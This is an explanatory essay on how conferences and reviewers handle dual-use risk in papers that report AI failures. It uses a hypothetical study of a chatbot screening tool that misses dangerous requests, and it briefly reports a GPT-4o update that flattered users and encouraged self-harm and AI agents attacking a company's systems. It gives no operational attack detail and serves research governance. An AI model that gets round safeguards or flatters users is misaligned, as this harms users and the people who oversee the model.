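# Peer review and ethical guidelines for dual-use risk in AI publications

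## What dual-use risk means for papers about AI failures

Dual-use research has a legitimate purpose, but someone could also use its results to cause harm. The idea took shape in the life sciences, where a laboratory studying how a virus spreads may learn things useful to someone who wants to spread it. A US government panel, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, applies the term to biological research with a "legitimate scientific purpose that may be misused to pose a biologic threat". Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together technology companies, academics and civil society groups, quotes that definition in its white paper *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021) and argues that AI research fits it too.

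Much of the early debate about dual-use risk in AI concerned new capabilities, such as realistic fake video. Failure reports, which document how an AI system or a safeguard against misuse fails, raise the problem differently because the description of the failure is itself the contribution.

Suppose a company runs a public chatbot with a screening tool that reads each request and blocks the dangerous ones. A university team sends the tool several thousand test requests and finds that it misses many dangerous inputs of a certain kind. The company learns from this finding that it has a problem, while an attacker learns rather little from the finding alone. But the paper may also include operational detail, meaning the code, data, prompts and procedure that let a reader reproduce the failure. The company's engineers can use this detail to confirm the fault, other researchers can use it to check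 the claim, and anyone else can use it to get past the tool. If the dangerous requests concern weapons, for example, the paper may be a high-risk failure report, meaning one whose details would materially help someone cause serious harm. A paper showing that a chatbot is bad at arithmetic is also a failure report, but nobody could do much damage with it.

### Why researchers publish failures

The most obvious reason to publish AI failures is that a company cannot fix a gap it does not know about, and its customers cannot allow for one. Publication also lets outsiders check companies' safety claims. If the maker of a screening tool advertises that the tool stops nearly all dangerous requests, an outside test is the only check that does not depend on the maker's word. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) warns that delayed or partial disclosure lets failure modes stay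 hidden and weakens external review. It proposes that researchers release code and data from the start of a study, subject to graded limits on disclosure, and that journals and conferences treat published critiques as contributions in their own right.

Defenders also build on published failures. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), which discusses AI systems that carry out research, argues that broadly suppressing dual-use knowledge could impede medicine, public health and defensive work. It would restrict publication only of exceptionally dangerous procedural information. In a failure report, that means some of the operational detail and seldom the finding.

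However, as Crootof (2019) points out in *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms*, researchers can always release work later but cannot take it back once it is out. She does not conclude that they should withhold work whenever they are in doubt, since a strict precautionary rule would block useful work along with the harmful.

Researchers often see the risk and do little about it. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (2025) surveyed papers on AI agents that carry out hacking tasks, where the dual-use risk is obvious. Researchers acknowledged the risk in 57% of the papers and reported countermeasures in 15%. In 48% of the 31 papers where they acknowledged it, they reported no countermeasure of any kind. The sample is small, and 43% of all the papers came without code, which may sometimes have been an unexplained precaution. Even so, the gap is too wide to rely on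 researchers' awareness alone, and it matters who else sees a paper before the public does.

### How a paper reaches its readers

AI researchers publish mostly through large annual conferences. Submissions to one of the biggest, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), grew from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025, according to NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). Its 2025 fact sheet lists 21,921 technical reviewers and 641 ethics reviewers, about one ethics reviewer for every 34 technical ones (NeurIPS, 2025). The 2026 procedure in its Main Track Handbook (NeurIPS, 2026) is a fair guide to how the large conferences work.

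Many authors first post a preprint, a version of the paper that appears online before or without peer review. NeurIPS permits this. They then submit an anonymous paper with a compulsory checklist on matters such as reproducibility and societal impact. They may also attach code and data, which reviewers must keep confidential. NeurIPS's *Call For Papers 2026* (2026) set the deadline at 6 May.

Reviewers, who are researchers in the field, score the paper and write comments. They can also raise an ethics flag, which sends the paper to separate ethics reviewers. An area chair, a more senior researcher in charge of a batch of papers, recruits the reviewers, leads their discussion and writes a summary judgement called a meta-review. Authors then answer each review in a rebuttal of up to 10,000 characters. They cannot submit a revised paper at this stage, so they can only promise to remove a dangerous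 passage. The area chair and a senior area chair then agree whether to accept the paper, and the programme chairs, who run the process, make the final decision. In 2026 authors heard the result on 24 September. Those with accepted papers upload a final version, and NeurIPS strongly encourages them to publish code and data with it.

A risky paper can be caught at eight points along this route, and the power to act changes hands several times.

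| Point | Who holds the power | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Planning and writing | Authors, their supervisors and, in a company, their employer | Change the experiment, leave out operational detail, warn the owner of the flawed system |
| 2. Preprint | Authors, and the site that hosts the preprint | Post, delay or withhold; the site can decline to host |
| 3. Submission | Authors and programme chairs | Authors choose what to include; the chairs can remove a paper that breaks the rules |
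| 4. Peer review | Reviewers and the area chair | Score the paper, ask for changes, raise an ethics flag |
| 5. Ethics review | Ethics reviewers | Advise and propose mitigations, but not reject |
| 6. Decision | Area chair, senior area chair and programme chairs | Accept or reject; the programme chairs can reject on ethical grounds whatever the scientific quality |
| 7. Final version and code release | Authors | Decide how much code and data to make public |
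| 8. After publication | The conference | Investigate, and revoke the paper's published status |

Ethics reviewers have the most relevant expertise but the least formal power. In its call for ethics reviewers, NeurIPS (2026) says that the main reviews are the sole process for accepting or rejecting papers and that rejection over gross ethical violations is rare. Area chairs have far more influence on the outcome. NeurIPS's *Refining the Review Cycle* (2026) tells them that their judgement "largely determines our program".

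Timing weakens the outside checks further. In 2026 the main ethics review period opened on 6 July, two months after the submission deadline. A team that posted its screening-tool study as a preprint on deadline day would have made its method public two months before that review began and about twenty weeks before the decision. Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026), in *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, add that by the time reviewers see a submission, its authors have usually chosen the problem, collected the data and finished most of the experiments. Reviewers have leverage while their scores can still change, but they lose it after a rejection, when the authors can submit the paper elsewhere.

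### GPT-2 and the first publication norms

The AI field's first prominent experiment with restricted publication began in February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs, but declined to release it in full. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI said it was concerned that people would use the model to generate deceptive, biased or abusive text at scale. The company published a technical paper and a much smaller version of the model, but withheld the training data, the training code and the full model's weights, which are the learned numbers needed to run it. OpenAI called the decision "an experiment in responsible disclosure" and said it was not sure the decision was right.

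OpenAI then released the model in stages, putting out larger versions one at a time and watching what happened in between. The first had 124 million parameters, a rough measure of a model's size (OpenAI originally said 117 million). A version with 355 million followed in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model, with about 1.5 billion, in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report on the staged release, says the pauses allowed time to analyse risks and benefits. Four outside research institutions studied the larger versions during the wait. One of them, Cornell University, found that readers gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the next largest, and OpenAI took the small difference as a reason to release the full model.

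At the end of the nine-month delay, OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far" but conceded that it could not be aware of all threats. That result is equally consistent with the delay having worked and with the model never having been very dangerous. The delay also did not prevent copying. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. The company had expected some copying and had aimed only to limit who could do it first and to allow time for discussion.

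Critics disputed even that benefit. Vanya Cohen, a recent graduate who had recreated the model, told MIT Technology Review that withholding it slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed replication. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, saw a threat to the field's culture of open publication and objected to the phrase "responsible disclosure". *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) describes responsible disclosure in computer security as privately notifying the affected party, agreeing on time for a patch and publishing afterwards. GPT-2 had no affected party to notify and no patch to wait for. Partnership on AI later made the same point about fake video, which exploits a weakness in human eyesight that no vendor can repair. The security analogy fits the screening-tool study and many other failure reports fairly well, because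 the tool has an owner who can change it.

The experiment changed behaviour for a while. Crootof lists several developers who limited their own releases in the following months, including the company Hugging Face and the university researchers behind a similar model called GROVER. She also warns that any such norm lets a company cite safety when it wants to protect a commercial secret. She proposes that researchers state openly what a system can do and why they are withholding parts of it, so that outsiders can judge those reasons.

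NeurIPS required broader impact statements in 2020 and replaced them with a checklist in 2021. The other major machine-learning conferences also adopted ethics flags. In May 2021, the Partnership on AI published six recommendations, two for each of three groups.

- **Individual researchers** should report more in their papers, namely the size and purpose of the contribution, its possible consequences and the computing power it took. They should also make discussion of consequences a normal part of research.
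- **Research leaders**, such as laboratory heads and managers, should review possible consequences early in a project, and should commend staff who point out negative ones.
- **Conferences and journals** should have peer reviewers judge how seriously authors have engaged with consequences, and should set up a separate process, with experts from several disciplines, to judge the risk itself.

The most important design choice is in the last pair, which separates the judgement of a paper's merit from the judgement of its dangers. If reviewers marked a paper down for describing dangers, authors would soon learn to describe fewer. Separate judgements let a conference reward candour and still act on the danger, for instance by redacting a passage or giving code only to vetted people. Partnership on AI singled out papers that demonstrate attacks as a case for such measures, because researchers need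 to warn of a weakness without giving others the means to exploit it. The organisation based its recommendations on workshops and consultations and had no trial results to support them. It presented them as a first step and listed ways they could backfire, including that a published discussion of possible misuse might show readers how to carry it out.

### Dual-use risk and the rest of research ethics

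Most of what researchers call ethics concerns matters other than dual-use risk. The Partnership on AI separates research integrity (honest and reproducible reporting) from research ethics in the narrow sense (how researchers treat the people and data in a study) and from downstream consequences (the effects on society once somebody applies the results). Fraud falls under integrity, and consent and privacy fall under research ethics. Fairness comes up both in the choice of data and in a system's later effects. Dual-use risk is a downstream matter because it depends on what other people might do with a finding after the study is over.

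American universities send research on human participants to institutional review boards, but these boards are not designed to assess dual-use risk. Federal rules tell them to weigh risks to participants and disregard the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained. Much AI research never reaches a board anyway, because a company funds it privately or it reuses existing data.

Computer security, the neighbouring field with the longest experience of publishing flaws, has the same division. *Ethics in Computer Security Research* (2025), a survey of published papers, found that all but 17 of the papers on human participants mentioned approval by a review board, while only 52 papers without human participants did. It also found that 257 papers mentioned disclosing vulnerabilities, so security researchers have tended to deal with dangerous findings by contacting whoever can fix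 the flaw, largely outside the board system.

Conference review forms show this inheritance too. On the 2026 form of the International Conference on Machine Learning, reproduced in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026), reviewers who flag a paper choose the expertise its ethics reviewer should have. The choices include bias, privacy, legal compliance, research practice, plagiarism and inappropriate applications, but none names dual-use risk. NeurIPS lists eight kinds of major concern, and its code of ethics mentions dual use. A high-risk failure report fits most naturally under "Safety and security"; the other seven kinds mostly cover participants, data, discrimination, the environment and human rights.

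The screening-tool study could pass nearly all of these checks. It has no human participants or personal data, it treats no group unfairly, and its results are true. The integrity rules would even push the team towards the riskier choice, since they call for enough information for others to reproduce the result, and here that includes the requests that got through.

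## Weighing what a paper gives attackers against what it gives defenders

Whether the screening-tool team should print the requests that got through depends largely on who would make more use of them. Shevlane and Dafoe (2019), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, offer a framework for that comparison. Attackers are people who would misuse a finding. Defenders are those who could prevent the misuse or limit the damage, such as the owner of a flawed system, its users and other researchers. The framework compares what each side could do after publication with what it could have done anyway. It has five factors:

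- **Counterfactual possession.** Either side may already have the knowledge, or may soon get it without the paper.
- **Capacity to absorb and apply the knowledge.** A paper helps only readers who can understand it and have the means to act on it.
- **Resources for finding a solution.** Publication may draw more people into work on a defence.
- **Availability of effective solutions.** Some flaws have a cheap and complete fix, while others have a partial remedy or none.
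- **Difficulty of spreading the solution.** A fix protects people only once it reaches the systems they use.

How much a paper helps attackers or defenders depends on whether they would have the knowledge without it and whether they can use it. A foreign intelligence service might find a gap in a screening tool on its own, and someone with no technical skill might be unable to use even a full description of it. Publication therefore makes the most difference to attackers who could follow a procedure but could not have devised it.

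AI may be enlarging that group. IBM's *When offensive security knowledge becomes AI training data* argues that published attack techniques end up in the training data of AI models, which help less skilled people carry them out. Novices once needed time to learn a technique, and defenders could use that time. Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher at the AI company Anthropic, said in March 2026 that the old balance between attackers and defenders "seems like it's probably coming to an end", according to Hindustan Times' *The Hacker Sent by Anthropic to Calm the Government's Nerves*.

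Public records do not yet show such a change. In *SoK*, Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) studied a decade of data on software vulnerabilities. Disclosures more than doubled in 2026. But among vulnerabilities that the US government listed as exploited within 90 days, the annual median wait for a listing stayed between two and five days from 2022 to 2026. The attack data cover only vulnerabilities published up to mid-July 2026, and they cannot show whether defenders have kept up or attackers have yet to use AI at scale.

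The other three factors concern defenders alone, and a weakness in one can cancel the benefit of the others. Extra researchers do little for users if the flaw has no fix, and a fix protects only the users who receive it. Publishing attacks also doesn't reliably produce an equal volume of work on defence. Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, sorted the papers cited in 16 reviews of the field and found 644 on attacks and 518 on defences. Attack papers outnumbered defence papers by about two to one at security conferences, although defence papers were slightly ahead at NeurIPS. Zhang's explanation is that breaking one version of one model can be enough for a paper, whereas reviewers expect a defence to withstand many attacks without making the model less useful. The count leaves out defences that companies build but don't publish, so it doesn't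 measure how many published flaws have been fixed.

### Why software may be a poor guide to AI

Shevlane and Dafoe accept that disclosing software flaws often favours defenders, because a vendor can usually correct the code and send users an update. They object that people debating AI publication borrowed this conclusion from computer security, although the conditions behind it may not hold for AI. An AI model learns its behaviour from data, so a failure may have no faulty line of code to correct. Some misuse, such as fake video, also harms people who never use the system. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) applies the same factors to the release of AI models. It repeats Shevlane and Dafoe's tentative conclusion that open publication will probably favour attackers as models become more capable, but adds that the balance varies with the model, its use and the parts released.

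A company that runs a model on its own computers can change it for every user at once. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) recounts that OpenAI went back to the previous version of GPT-4o after outside evaluators found that its April 2025 update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Ordinary software installed on users' machines can take much longer to repair. According to research cited by Lbath and colleagues, a patch in a large organisation can take more than six months to reach 90% of those machines.

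A full fix is less likely to exist for hosted models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, finds that developers have made progress against attempts to bypass safeguards but that attackers still succeed at a high rate. An update to the screening tool might block every request in the team's paper and still miss others of the same kind.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are harder to repair than models that run only on the developer's servers. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, but it could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over 3 million downloads a month. A hosting site can take such a model down, but copies survive elsewhere, and the developer cannot make anyone install a safer version. Users can also switch off any filter that is separate from the model. A paper describing a failure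 in an open-weight model may therefore stay useful to attackers for as long as people keep running the model.

Even where a central fix is possible, somebody has to receive the report and act on it. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) examined 264 AI vendors and found that 64% had a channel for reporting flaws, but only 18% explicitly recognised AI vulnerabilities. Lbath and colleagues found that outside software maintainers had fixed the flaws in 5% to 26% of reports sent in bulk, compared with 58% to 94% of reports from programmes that selected them carefully. The programmes also differed in the severity and validity of their reports, so careful selection may explain only part of the gap. Knowing who controls the running copies of a system, and whether they can repair it, is more useful to a reviewer than knowing whether the system counts as AI.

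### One finding at three levels of detail

Suppose a team finds that a screening tool missed 300 of 1,000 dangerous test requests of one kind. The team could reveal only that the tool has a gap, also report how often it fails, or publish the full procedure.

| What the paper reveals | What attackers gain | What defenders gain | What a reviewer can verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The failure exists** | A reason to search, and a rough idea of where | A warning, so that customers can add other protection and the company can investigate | Little beyond whether the claim is plausible |
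| **It occurs in 300 of 1,000 tests** | An estimate of how much effort an attack would take | A way to rank the fault against others and decide how far to rely on the tool | Whether the sample supports the rate, but not whether the requests were dangerous or the team counted correctly |
| **The full procedure** | A method they can use at once | The means to reproduce the fault, test a fix and check other products | Nearly everything, provided the tool has not changed since |

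How much defenders can do with a warning that omits technical details depends on whether they already have a remedy. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government and, as News' *Hugging Face CEO calls AI encryption warning risky, scary* (2026) reports, restricted access to the technical findings. Outsiders therefore cannot check the claim, but they can switch to newer cryptographic standards, which rest on different mathematics and do not share the weaknesses. Customers of the screening tool have no such replacement. A warning lets them be careful, but the company needs the failed requests to repair the tool.

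Both sides learn more from the failure rate. A sample of 1,000 puts the true rate between about 27% and 33%, with 95% confidence, if the test requests are a fair sample of their kind. An attacker who could write such requests would need three or four attempts on average to succeed, and would have a 97% chance of at least one success in ten attempts. These figures overstate the attacker's chances because they treat each attempt as independent, and a tool that blocks one request will probably block close copies of it. Knowing the rate also doesn't give the attacker any requests to use. The company learns that the fault is common enough to deserve urgent work.

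The full procedure is the most useful level of detail for defenders, but few of them need it. The company's engineers, the paper's reviewers and some researchers who want to repeat the test could receive it privately while everyone else reads the rate. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026), a study of how people manipulate AI search results, similarly published its measurements but withheld the templates for generating manipulative content. Its authors reasoned that businesses already sold such manipulation, so the numbers would help defenders more than manipulators. Taken strictly, the same reasoning would allow publishing the templates too, since manipulators can buy equivalents. Withholding them makes sense if free, tested templates would attract people who would not have paid. Participants at a workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) likewise favoured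 sharing general insights widely and sensitive details only with trusted technical bodies.

Describing a vulnerability is becoming harder to separate from explaining how to exploit it. Lbath and colleagues report that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model available only to selected partners, wrote working attacks on web browsers within hours, starting from public patches. The patches were meant for defenders and contained no attack instructions. If a capable model can reconstruct an attack method from a precise description of the flaw, removing the method from a paper protects less than it once did.

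### Questions a reviewer could answer

The five factors become usable in peer review when each has a question attached, along with the evidence that would help to answer it.

1. **Could attackers find this without the paper, and how soon?** Earlier publications, parallel discoveries and the time and money the team needed are all relevant.
2. **Who could use this procedure who could not act before?** The reviewer should assume that the reader has an AI assistant.
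3. **Who will work on a defence because of the paper?** A named owner who has already replied to the team is better evidence than a general hope that others will follow up.
4. **Does a fix work?** The authors should have tested it on requests that played no part in designing it.
5. **Who controls the running copies, and how long will repairs take?** The answer may differ between a hosted service and a downloaded model.

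The reviewer can then ask how each answer would change if the authors removed a particular operational detail. If removing the successful requests would stop most attackers and hardly weaken the evidence, the authors should probably remove them.

Two careful reviewers could still reach different conclusions about the screening-tool study. Suppose two graduate students found the gap in three weeks, and the company has since released an update that blocks all 300 requests. One reviewer recommends full publication because she thinks criminals could find the gap too, and that the update has removed most of the danger. The other notes that the students had expert training and that nobody tested the update on new requests. He also suspects that other companies' tools have the same gap, so he recommends publishing the rate but withholding the requests.

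The cautious reviewer and the optimist disagree mainly about rediscovery, and the available data cannot settle the question. Lbath and colleagues cite an estimate that other people rediscover about 5.7% of privately held software vulnerabilities each year. The cautious reviewer could cite this as evidence that secrets tend to last. The optimist could answer that the estimate comes from ordinary software, and that AI agents now search for flaws much faster than people did. But agents that speed up rediscovery may also help more readers exploit what the paper reveals, which would weaken her argument.

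The two might also disagree about whether to judge only the paper or also the strand of research it belongs to. Shevlane and Dafoe suggest assessing both. If 20 earlier papers describe similar gaps, the optimist can say that one more adds little, while her colleague can reply that reviewers could have excused each of the 20 for the same reason. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* raises the same problem about open-weight models, where small increases in risk from successive releases can compound into a large one. Programme chairs are better able to judge a whole strand than a reviewer who sees one submission at a time.

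The framework has no weights or common unit that the chairs could use to decide which reviewer is right, but they can see from the separate answers where the reviewers disagree. In this case, they could ask the authors to test the update on new requests, which would resolve part of the disagreement.

### The argument between openness and restraint

Disputes over single papers often reflect wider views about publication. *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research* (Whittlestone and Ovadya, 2019) examines why the GPT-2 announcement split the field. Whittlestone and Ovadya accept that some researchers treat openness as a fundamental value and may reject any restriction on principle, but they suspect that most disagreements come from more specific beliefs. These beliefs concern which risks matter most (misuse, for example, or a few wealthy groups controlling AI), whether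 restriction would prevent misuse, and whether much more dangerous systems will arrive soon enough to justify preparing now.

Doubts about whether withholding research works usually start from rediscovery. If attackers will find a flaw anyway, secrecy mostly keeps defenders uninformed. Anthropic and OpenAI each found cryptographic weaknesses independently, but this is weaker evidence of rediscovery than it looks, because two companies with some of the world's best models may find things that ordinary criminals cannot. AI capabilities also spread quickly. Lbath and colleagues estimate that open-weight models could find and confirm software flaws without human help about ten months after the first system did. In many cases, therefore, withholding research can only delay attackers. Whittlestone and Ovadya argue that a delay can still make a substantial difference if defenders use it to prepare,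 as they do in computer security.

Secrecy also leaves users exposed to flaws they cannot plan around, and vendors may delay fixes without public pressure. An institution may withhold findings for reasons unrelated to safety. According to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, a US government exercise found 139 new ways around AI safeguards, but the government never published the report, reportedly for political reasons.

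Some evidence suggests that disclosure need not bring more attacks. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave a group of large US firms early access to Mythos Preview in April 2026 so that they could search their own and open-source software for flaws. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, found that these firms more than doubled their vulnerability disclosures relative to Chinese and Russian technology firms. The share of their vulnerabilities that attackers exploited within a month fell by about two thirds from 1.4%, and the number exploited did not change. These firms could repair their own products, and fixed reported flaws as quickly as before, so the result is weaker evidence about flaws that nobody can fix. A defender of restraint can also answer that the first two levels in the example give users the information they need, though that justifies withholding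 only the procedure.

The objection about power is harder to answer. When OpenAI withheld GPT-2, the computer scientist Anima Anandkumar said in The Verge's *AI researchers debate the ethics of sharing potentially harmful programs* that the decision put academics "at a big disadvantage". Glasswing, which restricted a model rather than a paper, shows what can happen to people outside the chosen group. Mosk found that independent researchers who had worked only on the selected firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws in it after the launch and moved to other companies' code. Firms in China and Russia could not join, and Mosk concludes that the restricted release created a gap in software security between countries.

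Restrictions can hinder defenders as well as attackers. When Hugging Face tried to analyse an attack on its systems by OpenAI's agents, safeguards in commercial models blocked the work and the company turned to an open-weight Chinese model, according to Information Age's *'Superhuman' AI agents are actively stealing your data*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, later responded to the cryptography announcement by calling for openness so that defenders could adapt. He also objected to two companies being able to create a national security risk.

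Whittlestone and Ovadya think established procedures and institutions could reduce the concentration of power, partly by curbing the use of safety as a pretext for secrecy, a misuse Crootof also warned about. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* proposes one such procedure. A committee with an independent member would approve each restriction, sign a public record of it and set a date or condition for reconsidering it. Anyone could challenge the decision before a new committee, at least half of whose members had no part in the original decision. Nobody has shown that this would work in practice, and even if it did, a researcher who lost an appeal would still lack the code.

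Both camps can also overstate how open the field is. Whittlestone and Ovadya observed in 2019 that few laboratories always published systems that others could run, or enough data and code to make replication easy. Commercial and practical reasons already shaped what they released, when and to whom. A reviewer who asks a team to withhold 300 requests is therefore asking it to consider safety alongside those reasons.

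Of the three kinds of belief, those about future needs have changed most since 2019. At the time, it was reasonable to think that seriously dangerous findings were too far off to justify new rules. That view is hard to defend now that models uncover weaknesses in the internet's cryptography. Doubts about whether restriction works, and about who would control it, apply whether or not the danger is remote.

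## What authors must declare: codes of ethics, checklists and ethics statements

Reviewers can assess a paper's dangers more easily if its authors have already described them, and conferences have three ways of making authors do so. A code of ethics sets out how the conference expects researchers to behave. With a checklist, every team answers the same short questions. In an ethics statement, authors explain in their own words what harm their work could do and what they did about it. NeurIPS has tried all three. The USENIX Security Symposium, one of the four leading conferences on computer security, relies mainly on a compulsory ethics statement.

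### The NeurIPS impact statement of 2020

In 2020 NeurIPS required every paper to include a statement of its broader impact on society, both good and bad. The statement did not count towards the page limit, and researchers whose work was very theoretical could write that it did not apply to them. NeurIPS was unclear about how the statement could affect a paper's acceptance. *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021) points out that NeurIPS told authors no paper would be rejected solely because of its statement, but its call for papers allowed rejection on ethical grounds.

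*AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) collected the ethics statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. The statements averaged 169 words, or about seven sentences. The shortest were just "Not applicable", and the longest, in OpenAI's GPT-3 paper, was 4,337 words. About 10% of papers in effect opted out, with rates of 25% among theory papers and 1% among papers on the social aspects of machine learning.

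Authors also wrote about benefits more often than harms. Words meaning "positive" appeared 4.6 times per statement and words meaning "negative" 3.6 times, though Ashurst and colleagues call this measure crude. Misuse got little attention. The word "malicious" appeared 113 times in the whole collection, so at most 6% of statements used it, while "privacy" appeared 403 times. Authors may, however, have described misuse in other terms.

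Nanayakkara and colleagues closely read a random sample of 300 statements. Authors discussed bias or fairness in 24% of them and privacy in 19%. In about 21%, they suggested how to make AI safer or more effective, for example by checking a model's assumptions, developing ways to detect fake video or passing new regulations. Most of these suggestions were for future work. Authors indicated who should act in 24% of the statements, and in another 7% they made recommendations without assigning responsibility.

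Some authors argued that their method only improved on existing ones and was therefore unlikely to help anyone misuse the technology. This is the question of counterfactual possession from Shevlane and Dafoe's framework, and a brief reassurance doesn't answer it. The authors would have to show who already had the capability and how much easier it was to use after the improvement.

Many projects were already well advanced when NeurIPS announced the rule, so the statements came late in the research. In a survey of 50 researchers that both studies cite, most respondents had spent less than two hours on the statement, and just under half had spent less than one. Ashurst and colleagues attribute much of the statements' weakness to incentives, since NeurIPS set no standard of quality and gave authors little reason to do more than the minimum. They also warn against judging the idea of requiring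 statements on a single year with so little guidance.

The separate statement lasted only one year. After surveying authors, the 2021 programme chairs replaced it with a checklist. One question was whether the authors had discussed potential negative societal impacts, which they could now do anywhere in the paper. But the discussion now counted towards the page limit, so it competed with the results for space, and anyone studying what authors wrote had to search whole papers for it.

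### The NeurIPS Code of Ethics in 2026

NeurIPS still uses the checklist, now backed by a Code of Ethics. In its 2026 handbook, NeurIPS tells reviewers that answering "no" to some questions is typically not grounds for rejection, and that they should generally reward authors who are open about possible harm. The policy follows the Partnership on AI's advice to separate a paper's merit from its dangers.

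Several clauses of the code apply to failure reports. Under the safety clause, authors should consider whether people could use their technology to injure or kill, including through misuse. NeurIPS refuses research whose main goal is to make weapons more lethal. If authors see a risk that applications of their work could open security vulnerabilities or cause serious accidents, under the security clause they should take "concrete steps to recommend or implement ways to protect against" it.

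The clause on responsible release has two parts. Authors should release models with a high risk of misuse only with safeguards, such as a code of conduct that users must accept. Authors who expose a vulnerability in a system should follow the system owner's disclosure procedures. The checklist's question on safeguards serves the same purpose. The screening-tool team has no model to release, so only the second part clearly applies to it, and the team can follow that part only if the company has a disclosure procedure.

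A separate clause on reproducibility conflicts with this, because it calls for the team to submit what others would need to repeat its result, including the 300 successful requests. The code gives neither clause priority.

While the paper is under review, authors can reconcile the two clauses by putting the requests in the supplementary file, which reviewers must keep confidential, and leaving them out of the paper. This satisfies the wording of the reproducibility clause, which covers what authors submit. However, reviewers don't have to read supplementary files, and the solution works only until the decision. If NeurIPS accepts the paper, it encourages the team to publish code and data "when appropriate", which the team must judge for itself.

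### The USENIX stakeholder analysis

Every paper submitted to the 2026 USENIX security symposium had to include an appendix of up to one page titled "Ethical Considerations". The appendix did not count toward the normal page limit. The chairs could reject a paper without review if the appendix was missing, had the wrong title or lacked required information.

Authors had to write a stakeholder analysis covering everyone the research might affect, unless they justified using another method. The guidelines suggest starting from the four principles of the Menlo Report, a 2012 framework for research on information technology: beneficence (weighing harms against benefits), respect for persons, justice, and respect for law and the public interest. The table shows how the screening-tool team might complete each step.

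| Step | What USENIX expects from authors | What the screening-tool team might write |
|---|---|---|
| Stakeholders | List all the people and organisations that the research may affect, including the team and society at large | The tool's owner and its customers, owners of similar tools, people an attacker could harm, and the students who had to read dangerous material |
| Impacts | Explain how the experiments affected each of them, and how publication may affect them now and later | The tests used some of the company's computing time. Publishing the requests could help attackers as well as the owners of similar tools |
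| Mitigations | Describe the steps taken to reduce harm, and any harm that remains | We gave the company all 300 requests and left them out of the paper. Similar tools may still have the gap |
| Decisions | Justify the decision to do the research and the decision to publish it | Only an outside test could check the company's claims. Customers need the failure rate, but they do not need the requests |

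The two decisions in the last row are the most useful part of the procedure for dual-use risk. The screening-tool tests harmed nobody while they were running, and a team that had to justify only the experiment could stop there. Having to justify publication too makes the team think about what readers will do with the paper. USENIX adds that the most ethical choice is sometimes not to do the research, or not to publish it once it is complete.

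USENIX also says authors may not justify their work by pointing to something similar an earlier team did, because circumstances and knowledge change. Approval from an institutional review board isn't enough either, since USENIX doesn't expect boards to understand security research. If two ethical principles lead to different conclusions, authors should explain why they followed one over the other. When registering a paper, they must attest that their plans for after publication are ethical. Separate rules cover reporting flaws to a system's owner before submission and explaining why any code or data are missing.

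These requirements have quickly become stricter. For the 2025 symposium, USENIX required authors to consider ethics thoroughly but did not require them to follow its guidelines precisely. The ACM Conference on Computer and Communications Security (CCS), another of the four leading conferences, adopted the USENIX policy as its own guidance for 2026.

USENIX expects authors to describe the harms they have not mitigated as well as those they have. This encourages honesty, but a team could list a serious danger, record that it took no action and still have a complete appendix. Publication would then depend on how hard reviewers questioned the team's decision to publish.

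### What authors wrote before the rules tightened

In 2024, when discussing ethics was still optional at the four leading security conferences, most of their papers did not discuss it. *Ethics in Computer Security Research* (Sri Ramulu, Gonzalez Rodriguez et al., 2025) examined all 1,154 papers and found no discussion of ethics in 839, or 73%. Of the other 315, 270 had a dedicated ethics section.

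Authors were much more likely to discuss ethics if they had studied people. Of the 116 papers involving human participants, 102 (88%) discussed ethics. By subtraction, the rate among the remaining papers was about 21%. Many of those papers were theoretical or proposed better designs, and may have had little to discuss. But a failure report usually has no human participants either, so its authors work in the part of the field where discussing ethics is least common. Only 159 of all the papers discussed the balance of risks and benefits. Some authors wrote that they had followed ethical guidelines without naming any.

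The audit of papers on hacking agents covered more dangerous work. It found that researchers acknowledged dual-use risk far more often than they acted on it. The auditors collected 54 papers from 2023 to 2026, 35 from peer-reviewed venues and 19 preprints. They scored each paper on eleven dimensions, drawn partly from the Menlo Report and from the rules that security conferences adopted for 2026. They then compared the papers with seven requirements in those rules.

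| Requirement | What the 54 papers contained |
|---|---|
| A titled ethics section, compulsory at USENIX Security and the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy | 37% had one, and another 31% discussed ethics elsewhere |
| Stakeholder analysis | 56% named at least two stakeholders and the benefits to them; 31% considered attackers |
| Weighing of harms and benefits | 44% stated both; 7% weighed them and recorded a decision |
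| Mitigations | 91% protected the laboratory; 15% had a concrete measure against misuse |
| Discussion of dual-use risk | 57% acknowledged it |
| Disclosure of review by an ethics board | None of the nine papers where a board might have been relevant mentioned one |
| Disclosure of vulnerabilities | The one team that found new vulnerabilities reported them; none of the nine that bypassed a model's safeguards told its provider |

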